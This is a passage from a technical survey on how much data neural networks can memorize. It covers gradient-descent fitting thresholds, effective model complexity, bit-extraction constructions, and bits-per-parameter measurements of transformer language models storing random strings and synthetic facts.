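Geiger and colleagues also offer an explanation of why training doesn't get stuck in large networks. If training stops with some points unfitted, each of those points can block at most one direction in the space of weights. The group found that about half of all directions lead downhill in the rest of the loss's curvature. The unfitted points must block all of these, or training would continue, so a stuck network with $P$ parameters has at least $P/2$ unfitted points. This is impossible with $N$ training points if $P>2N$. ReLU networks have kinks in their loss that block another 21 to 25% of directions, which weakens the bound to about $4N$. The argument is not a proof, since it assumes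 that the share of downhill directions stays near one half. The bound is also loose, because the measured threshold of about $0.35N$ is eleven times lower.

Spigler, Geiger and colleagues (2018), in *A jamming transition from under- to over-parametrization affects generalization in deep learning*, trained networks to separate odd from even digits in MNIST, with each image reduced to its components along the ten directions in which the images vary most. The smallest network that could be trained to fit these real labels was much smaller than for random data, and its size grew more slowly than the number of images. The researchers could not tell whether it would keep growing or level off. The bound from mutual coverings gives a sufficient size that levels off if the two classes stay a fixed distance apart, but it doesn't guarantee that gradient descent can fit the data with a network of that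 size.

### The largest sample that training can fit

Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?*, made the most extensive measurements of effective model complexity (EMC). They trained each network on a small sample. If it reached 100% training accuracy, they drew a larger sample and trained again from new random weights, repeating this until the network failed. After a failure they tried three more random seeds. Accepting 98% accuracy instead of 100% did not change the results much.

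A network might fail to fit its data only because training ended too early, so they required every run to pass three checks. The gradient, which shrinks to zero at a minimum of the loss, had to fall below a threshold set by hand for each type of network. The average loss had to go ten epochs without decreasing. Finally, the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, could have no eigenvalue below $-0.01$, since a clearly negative eigenvalue means that the loss still curves downward in some direction. Nakkiran and colleagues had not checked the Hessian.

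With a tolerance of 0.01, a network can pass the check while its loss is still falling very slowly. Geiger and colleagues followed one small network for ten million steps and still found eleven negative eigenvalues, all between $-0.0001$ and zero. Eigenvalue sizes aren't directly comparable across experiments, but the EMC is best read as what a network can fit in a careful training run of ordinary length.

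Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues used MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and three tabular datasets on forests, incomes and credit. Because a large network can fit all of these, they also generated 20 million synthetic images in ten classes with a diffusion model. Networks fitted the most samples from the tabular datasets. Among the image datasets, they fitted the most samples from MNIST and the fewest from ImageNet, the same order as their accuracy on new images.

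With the synthetic images, the researchers varied the inputs and the labels separately, for fully connected and for convolutional networks:

| Training data | Fully connected network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Real labels | fewer samples than parameters | more samples than parameters |
| Random labels | far fewer than with real labels | far fewer than with real labels |
| Gaussian noise as inputs | more than with real labels | far fewer than with real labels |
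| Pixels in a fixed random order | same as with real labels | fewer than with real labels |

The order of the pixels can't matter for a fully connected network, because reordering the inputs only reorders the weights of the first layer. A convolutional network applies small filters to neighboring pixels, so scrambling the pixels removes the structure that it uses. This structure lets it fit more correctly labeled images than it has parameters, which one wouldn't expect from a worst-case parameter count. Convolutional networks also fitted more random labels per parameter than fully connected ones, so their advantage doesn't come entirely from patterns in the labels.

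With random labels, both types fitted far fewer samples than they had parameters, and the number of samples grew in proportion to the number of parameters. Geiger and colleagues measured 2.8 points per parameter, but in a much easier setting, with two classes instead of ten, well-spread random points instead of similar images, and millions of training steps. The way of counting parameters probably also contributes to the gap. A neuron connected to every input of a 128-by-128 color image has 49,152 weights, but images vary mostly along far fewer directions, so many of these weights add little. Spigler and colleagues reduced their images to ten numbers so that the first layer would not contain most of the weights.

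When Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues merged the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into fewer, real labels became easier to fit but random labels became harder. The result for random labels was unexpected because a random label carries 6.6 bits with 100 classes but only 1 bit with two, so fewer classes would make random labels easier to fit if storage space were the limit. The researchers suggest that random labels with few classes force the network to give many dissimilar images the same label, although it tends to group similar ones. The finding implies that these networks fail to fit their training data well before their weights run out of storage space.

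In an experiment that supports the same conclusion, a convolutional network with 8-bit weights fitted one randomly labeled sample for every four weights. Each label carries 3.3 bits of information and four weights can store 32 bits, so the labels carry about a tenth as much information as the weights can store.

On real labels, SGD fitted more samples than full-batch gradient descent and about as many as Shampoo, an optimizer that also uses the loss's curvature. SGD's advantage over full-batch gradient descent disappeared on random labels. Weight decay reduced the number of samples a network could fit, and ReLU networks fitted more samples than tanh networks, even though training reached a minimum with both. Adding layers increased the EMC more per parameter than widening them, but depth made no difference in Geiger and colleagues' small networks.

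EMC counts only complete fits. In *Measuring Neural Network Complexity via Effective Degrees of Freedom*, Zhou and Landsittel (2026) use a measure that also works for networks that don't fit their data. They flip a few labels, retrain the network, and record how far its predictions at those points follow the change. The sum over all points is the network's degrees of freedom, which equals the number of points if the network fits whatever labels it gets. They applied the measure to networks with two to ten hidden neurons. It requires many retrainings for a single dataset, which would be a serious obstacle for large networks.

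### Two gaps in opposite directions

Gradient descent can fit real labels with smaller networks than it needs for random labels. To fit random labels, it needs larger networks than the existence theorems require.

MNIST illustrates how much smaller a network can be when the labels are real. Ten parameters per image, the count that held for 4,000 images with the squared loss, would come to 700,000 parameters for all 70,000 images. Lee and colleagues' polytope networks, found by gradient descent with repeated compression, classify almost all 70,000 images correctly with 37,485 parameters, though classification doesn't require them to output exact values.

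For random labels, weight precision limits how much smaller a network could be than the trained ones. With $2^{20}$ points and coin-flip labels, training needs about 370,000 parameters if the ratio of 2.8 points per parameter still holds at this size. A network with 32-bit weights needs at least 32,768 parameters for almost every labeling, because its weights must store one bit per point. It could therefore be at most about 11 times smaller than the trained network. The theorems with about $\sqrt N$ parameters allow a much larger reduction as $N$ grows, but only with more bits per weight.

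Constant factors also matter. The explicit construction of width 12 is larger than the trained network at $2^{20}$ points. At $2^{40}$ points, it has about 3.5 billion parameters, while the trained network would need around 390 billion.

Pruning, which deletes a network's less important weights, provides some direct evidence that training fails to find smaller networks that could fit the data. *No Free Prune* (2024) compares networks with equal numbers of remaining weights on data with many random labels. Networks pruned after training fitted more of the labels than networks pruned before training without regard to the data. So there are sparse networks that fit more labels than training achieves with a sparse network of the same size chosen in advance. Part of the difference arises because the choice of which connections to keep itself stores information about the labels.

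### Why gradient descent misses the bit-extraction weights

*MEDAL* (2026) notes that a theorem proving suitable weights exist doesn't guarantee that gradient-based training finds them at modest widths. There are strong reasons to expect that it won't for networks that decode labels from the digits of their weights.

The long weights don't fit into the standard 32-bit number format, so an optimizer that uses this format can't reach them. By the counting bound, every network with about $\sqrt N$ parameters that fits arbitrary labels has this problem when $N$ is large.

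Higher precision would not be enough, because these networks are extremely sensitive to errors in their weights. Even in the small network that uses ten folds to fit the 1,025 alternating labels, each fold doubles any error in its input, so the nine folds after the first multiply an error in the first fold's output by 512. The final output stays on the correct side of $\tfrac12$ only if that first output is accurate to about one part in a thousand. If the weights are off by 1%, the network gets nearly half of the labels wrong, about as many as guessing would.

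Gradient descent needs a loss that decreases as the weights approach the solution. In the bit-extraction network, the loss is about as high near the solution as far away, except in a tiny region around it, and random starting weights almost never land in that region. The network doubles a stored number about 12,600 times, so the region is only about $2^{-12{,}600}$ wide in the weight that stores the number. This argument applies to known constructions and is not a theorem about all possible ones.

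Froese and Hertrich's NP-hardness result implies that, unless P = NP, any training method that runs in polynomial time, including gradient descent, fails on some datasets to find the smallest network with one hidden layer that fits the data.

### Sizes at which gradient descent provably succeeds

The first general guarantees that gradient descent fits the training data required very wide networks. In 2018, Simon Du and colleagues proved that gradient descent fits any $N$ points with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons if no two inputs are parallel and the number of neurons is at least of order $N^6$, times a factor that depends on the data. In a network this wide, each weight has to move only slightly to correct the output. Almost every neuron stays active on the same points as at the start, so the output is nearly a linear function of the weights. Fitting the data is then nearly the same as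 solving $N$ linear equations, which gradient descent does reliably.

Later proofs reduced the required size. Samet Oymak and Mahdi Soltanolkotabi showed in 2019 that order $N^2$ parameters are enough for networks with one hidden layer. In the same year, Amit Daniely proved that SGD can fit random points on a sphere with random labels using order $N$ parameters, up to logarithmic factors. For 10,000 points, with all constants and other factors set to 1, the three results give $10^{24}$ neurons, 100 million parameters and 10,000 parameters.

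Proofs that treat the network as linear in its weights can't lower the required number of parameters much further. A linear function of $P$ weights can match arbitrary real-valued labels on at most $P$ points, and by Cover's theorem it can typically separate two randomly labeled classes only up to $2P$ points. The networks of Geiger and colleagues fitted 2.8 points per parameter, so their hidden neurons must have changed substantially during training. A proof that covers these networks would have to account for those changes.

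## Measuring how much language models can store

A language model predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. Most language models are transformers. A transformer looks up a vector for each token in an embedding table, then passes the vectors through alternating attention and feed-forward (MLP) layers. Attention layers combine information from different positions in the text, and feed-forward layers process each position separately.

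Image classifiers often fit all their training data, but large language models are trained on far more text than their weights can store. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters (32 gigabytes of weights) trained on 15 trillion tokens (about 7 terabytes of text). For such models, researchers measure how many bits of information about the training data the weights hold per parameter.

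### Random strings

A model can complete a training text correctly without having stored it, for example by adding two numbers or by having learned good English. Morris and colleagues avoid this problem by training on random strings. Each string has 64 tokens, drawn independently from 2,048 possible ones, so a token carries 11 bits and a string 704 bits. Neither the earlier tokens nor the other strings help to predict a token, so a model can beat chance only by storing something about that string. This is like training an image classifier on random labels, with each token as a label and the tokens before it as the input.

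Unlike effective model complexity, the method counts partial storage. If a model gives the correct token a probability of $p$, encoding that token takes $\log_2(1/p)$ bits. With pure guessing, that is 11 bits. If training raises the probability to one half, encoding takes 1 bit, so the model has stored 10 bits about this token.

Morris and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models with one to eight layers for a million steps each. The models stored small datasets completely. On larger datasets, storage leveled off at an average of 3.5 bits per parameter for 16-bit weights. A model with 6.86 million parameters held 25.1 million bits, equivalent to about 35,700 complete strings. Using 32-bit weights raised the average only to 3.8, so most of the added precision did not increase storage.

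By the counting argument, a network with 16-bit weights could be at most about 4.6 times smaller than these models and still store the same amount of random data.

Morris and colleagues measured how much information specific to the training set a model stored from real web text by comparing it with a larger model trained on much more text. This amount rose with the size of the dataset until the dataset exceeded the model's capacity, and then fell. Error on new text peaked near the same point and then dropped, another case of double descent. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model at capacity has to save space by sharing information between passages. With enough training data, the models completed passages from the training set no more often than new ones.

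### Random facts

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured storage with invented biographies. Each person has a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, chosen at random, and works in the city where the employer has its headquarters. With 67,200 possible dates, 200 cities, 300 universities, 100 majors and 263 employers, the five random facts take about 47 bits per person, plus one for the pronoun and a few to specify which names occur. The training text expresses each fact in many different wordings. They then tested how accurately the model reproduced the facts and calculated the fewest bits any model would need to reach that accuracy.

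Their models stored 2 bits per parameter if each fact appeared 1,000 times during training, but only 1 bit if it appeared 100 times. At 2 bits, a model with 100 million parameters can hold the biographies of roughly 4 million people. The 2-bit capacity held across various widths, depths and architectures, even for transformers without feed-forward layers. Rounding the trained weights to 8 bits did not reduce the capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits lowered it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

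The other text in the training data can affect how many facts a model stores more than its architecture does. When seven of every eight training tokens came from useless text, models that saw each useful fact 100 times stored 20 times fewer of them than models trained without the useless text. Putting a special token in front of the useful text reduced the gap to a factor of 2, so the weights had room for many of the facts that the models had failed to store.

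### Why the figures range from 0.8 to 4

Other studies have applied these methods in different settings:

| Study | What the model stores | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Song and Ye (2026), *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | one random label per input | 0.8 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | random facts, 100 exposures | 1 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | random facts, 1,000 exposures | 2 |
| Tan, Du and Feng (2026), *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* | random strings, training only a small add-on | 2.0 to 3.4 |
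| Morris and colleagues | random strings, 16-bit weights | 3.5 |
| Morris and colleagues | random strings, 32-bit weights | 3.8 |
| Tan and colleagues | random strings, training all weights | 3.95 |

Song and Ye's low figure comes from a study of grokking, where a network does well on new data only long after it has fitted its training data. They measured capacity on transformers with about 5,600 to 20,700 parameters. They trained with strong weight decay and dropout, which randomly switches off part of the network at each step, and stopped after 100 epochs without noticeable improvement. Each of these choices probably reduced the amount stored.

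Song and Ye also found that the time needed to fit random labels grows exponentially with the fraction $f$ of the model's capacity that the labels take up. Reaching 99% training accuracy takes about $12\,e^{11.1f}$ epochs, which is 37 epochs at a tenth of capacity and about 3,100 at half. Short training runs therefore underestimate capacity most when the model is nearly full.

Tan and colleagues saw the same effect with random strings. When they trained all the weights of a model with 2.2 million parameters, it stored 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps, 3.62 after 64,000 and 3.95 after 256,000, and the figure was still rising slowly.

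Most of their experiments concern LoRA adapters, small matrices trained on top of a finished model while its own weights stay fixed. How much an adapter stores depends on which layers it is attached to. Of two adapters with about 37,000 parameters each, the one on the feed-forward layers stored 3.06 bits per parameter and the one on the attention layers stored 2.03.

The frozen weights can also limit how much an adapter stores. On a model with random weights, an adapter stored only 0.71 bits per parameter, because the fixed output layer could not give any token a probability above about 2%. Even a perfect adapter could then save only about half of each token's 11 bits. Multiplying the outputs by a single trainable number raised the amount stored to 3.23 bits per parameter.

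All these figures are lower bounds, since another training run might store more. They are still fairly close together, and within each study total storage grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) takes 2 to 4 bits per parameter as the usual range and uses this relationship to estimate models' undisclosed parameter counts from the facts they recall.

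### What the theorems say about transformers

Proportional growth seems to conflict with the theorems that need only about $\sqrt N$ parameters. Kajitsuka and Sato (2024) prove such a theorem for transformers in *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers*. Up to logarithmic factors, $\sqrt N$ parameters are enough to fit one label, such as the next token, for each of $N$ sequences if the vectors of different tokens are at least a minimum distance apart. Their transformer does not use the order of the tokens, so sequences with the same tokens and the same last token must have the same label.

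The construction needs only one attention layer. A feed-forward network first turns each token into a number, and attention averages these numbers over the sequence. The weights are chosen so that sequences with different tokens have different averages. A second feed-forward network then finds the label from the average and the last token, using the digit-reading method of Vardi and colleagues. The number of parameters hardly depends on sequence length, because the same weights process every token.

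The lower bound is also of order $\sqrt N$. If a sequence repeats a single token, attention averages identical vectors, so the transformer acts like a feed-forward network and the bound from VC dimension applies.

If every token has its own label, the sufficient number of parameters rises to about $\sqrt{nN}$ for $N$ sequences of length $n$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a million sequences of 1,000 tokens would take about 32,000 parameters instead of 1,000. Kajitsuka and Sato prove that this many are necessary, but only for a simplified form of attention that uses only the highest-scoring tokens.

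As in feed-forward networks, the savings require very long weights, here about $\sqrt N$ bits each, and disappear at fixed precision. Yu, Gao and Zhang (2025), in *Analyzing the Power of Chain of Thought through Memorization Capabilities*, prove that some sets of $N$ labeled sequences require at least order $N\log T/q$ parameters, where $T$ is the number of different tokens and $q$ the number of decimal digits per weight. The bound is the same if the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, since the same weights produce those steps. They also show that sequence length can matter at fixed precision, by constructing, for any network size, a set of at most ten long sequences that no transformer of that size can fit.

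The theory therefore predicts the proportional growth seen in the experiments when weights are 16-bit or 32-bit. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (Adler, 2025) similarly proves that an attention layer needs a number of key weights roughly proportional to the number of related token pairs it must recognize.

The required size also depends on what counts as a fit. *Next-token prediction capacity* (2024) argues for counting distinct contexts instead of documents, because a new document may contain no new contexts. It also requires the model to output a prescribed number for every token in the vocabulary, not just to rank the correct token first. Under this definition, a one-layer transformer needs on the order of $\omega N$ parameters to fit $N$ contexts with a vocabulary of $\omega$ tokens. For a million contexts and 50,000 tokens, that is on the order of 50 billion parameters.

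### A width of 19 for 49,920 facts

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) found in *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?* that the width a transformer needs to fit $N$ random facts grows only with the logarithm of $N$, much more slowly than in proportion to $N$.

Each fact consists of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Paris, capital of, France). The main experiment uses three relations and assigns each pair of subject and relation a random object from all $n$ entities, which gives $N=3n$ facts. The transformer has one attention layer and one feed-forward layer. It receives the subject and the relation and has to give the correct object the highest probability. Every entity and relation is a single token with its own row in the embedding table, which the model uses for both input and output.

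For each dataset, Basareh and colleagues searched for the smallest width $d$ (the number of entries in each token's vector) at which the model could learn the facts. They started at 32, halved the width until training failed, and then narrowed down the limit. A run succeeded if the model got every fact right for 50 steps in a row within 40,000 steps. Each step used the whole dataset, because unlucky random batches had set training back and raised the apparent minimum. They repeated the search with three random seeds for each of 120 combinations of settings such as the learning rate and weight decay.

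The smallest width, averaged over the seeds, rose from 3.3 for 45 facts to 19 for 49,920. On large datasets, doubling the number of facts adds about 2 to the width. A logarithmic curve with an offset fits the measurements, and statistical tests reject a power law. Measurements up to 6,240 facts were not enough to distinguish the two.

Outside the embedding table, the model has $12d^2+15d$ parameters, which is 4,617 at a width of 19. These parameters cannot store all 49,920 facts. Each object is one of 16,640 entities, so specifying it takes 14 bits, and the facts contain about 700,000 bits in total. At 32 bits each, these parameters hold at most 148,000 bits, so the embedding table must store the rest.

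The table has one row per token, so it grows with the number of entities. At 49,920 facts it has about 316,000 entries, or 99% of all parameters. Basareh and colleagues also report the count with the table included, which gives 2.0 to 2.2 bits per parameter for every dataset of at least 1,560 facts, the figure Allen-Zhu and Li found.

Constant storage per parameter even explains the logarithm. Each additional entity brings three facts of $\log_2 n$ bits and one row of $d$ numbers to hold them. If each number stores 2.2 bits, the width has to be about

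$$d\approx\frac{3\log_2 n}{2.2}.$$

For the three largest datasets, this formula gives widths of 16.4, 17.8 and 19.1, while the measured widths are 16.0, 17.3 and 19.0. The total number of parameters thus grows like $N\log N$, as does the information in the facts.

Another of their experiments makes it possible to check this with a much smaller table. They kept the number of facts at 9,216 but used fewer entities and more relations, which shrank the vocabulary by a factor of 48. The total parameter counts below follow from the widths they measured:

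| Entities | Relations | Smallest width | All parameters | Bits in the facts | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,216 | 1 | 6 | 55,800 | 121,400 | 2.2 |
| 3,072 | 3 | 15.3 | 50,200 | 106,800 | 2.1 |
| 576 | 16 | 38 | 40,400 | 84,500 | 2.1 |
| 96 | 96 | 45 | 33,600 | 60,700 | 1.8 |

In the last row, three quarters of the parameters are outside the table, but the model still stores almost 2 bits in each. If the table is smaller, the rest of the model has to be larger.

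The results for depth are similar. At a width of 8, the largest dataset that the model could fit grew from 730 facts with one layer to 4,850 with 16 layers. Capacity grew less than proportionally to the number of layers, but it was between 1.9 and 2.4 bits per parameter at every depth when all parameters are counted. The deeper models also used up more of the training budget, so they might have stored more with longer training.

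The constant of about 2 may be specific to the GPT-2 design. With OLMo-3, a more recent architecture, Basareh and colleagues fitted 6,240 facts at a width of 6 instead of 14.3. That is about 5.3 bits per parameter if inputs and outputs share a table, or 2.7 if they use separate tables.

### Facts that follow from other facts

Random facts have no structure for a model to use, so Basareh and colleagues repeated the search with two kinds of structured facts. In one dataset every relation is symmetric, like "sibling of", so each fact determines its reverse. In the other, the third relation combines the first two, as "grandmother of" combines "mother of" and "parent of", so a third of the facts follow from the rest. The first dataset contains slightly less than half as much information as random facts, and the second about two thirds as much.

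With 360 or more facts, models needed a smaller width for both structured datasets than for random facts, and the required width grew more slowly with the number of facts. The architecture, number of facts and vocabulary size were the same, so the difference comes from the structure of the data. In another dataset, some facts appeared much more often than others, but the required width grew much as it did for equally frequent facts. One would expect this, since repetition doesn't reduce the number of different facts.

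The savings depended on how carefully the researchers tuned the training. When they searched only over the learning rate and batch size, models needed the same width for random, symmetric and two-step facts. Without the table, the number of parameters then grew roughly like $N^{1.5}$. A smaller model could fit the structured facts, but training succeeded only with better settings.

Song and Ye's experiments with arithmetic show a smaller effect. They trained transformers on half of all division problems modulo a prime number. For the prime 113, this is 6,328 problems, and storing that many random labels would take about 55,000 parameters at their measured capacity. The smallest models that learned division well enough to solve the held-out problems too had slightly fewer parameters than that. Although a short rule generates all the answers, gradient descent did not fit them with a much smaller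 network.

Transformers can struggle to memorize facts from a real database even when they have more than enough parameters to store them. Changalidis and Härmä (2025), in *Capacity Matters*, trained transformers on relations between medical concepts from SNOMED, a large catalog of medical terms. Given 100,000 separate facts, the models learned at most about 88,000. They had at least 2.9 million parameters, which at 2 bits each could hold about three times the information in the facts.

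The models did better on paths through the same database, where each concept follows from a chain of earlier ones that gives the model more context for its prediction. With 100,000 paths, they predicted more than 99.5% of the concepts correctly and needed far fewer epochs than on separate facts. Changalidis and Härmä could not explain why some separate facts remained unlearned. Their small random batches may have contributed, since random batches made fitting harder for Basareh and colleagues.
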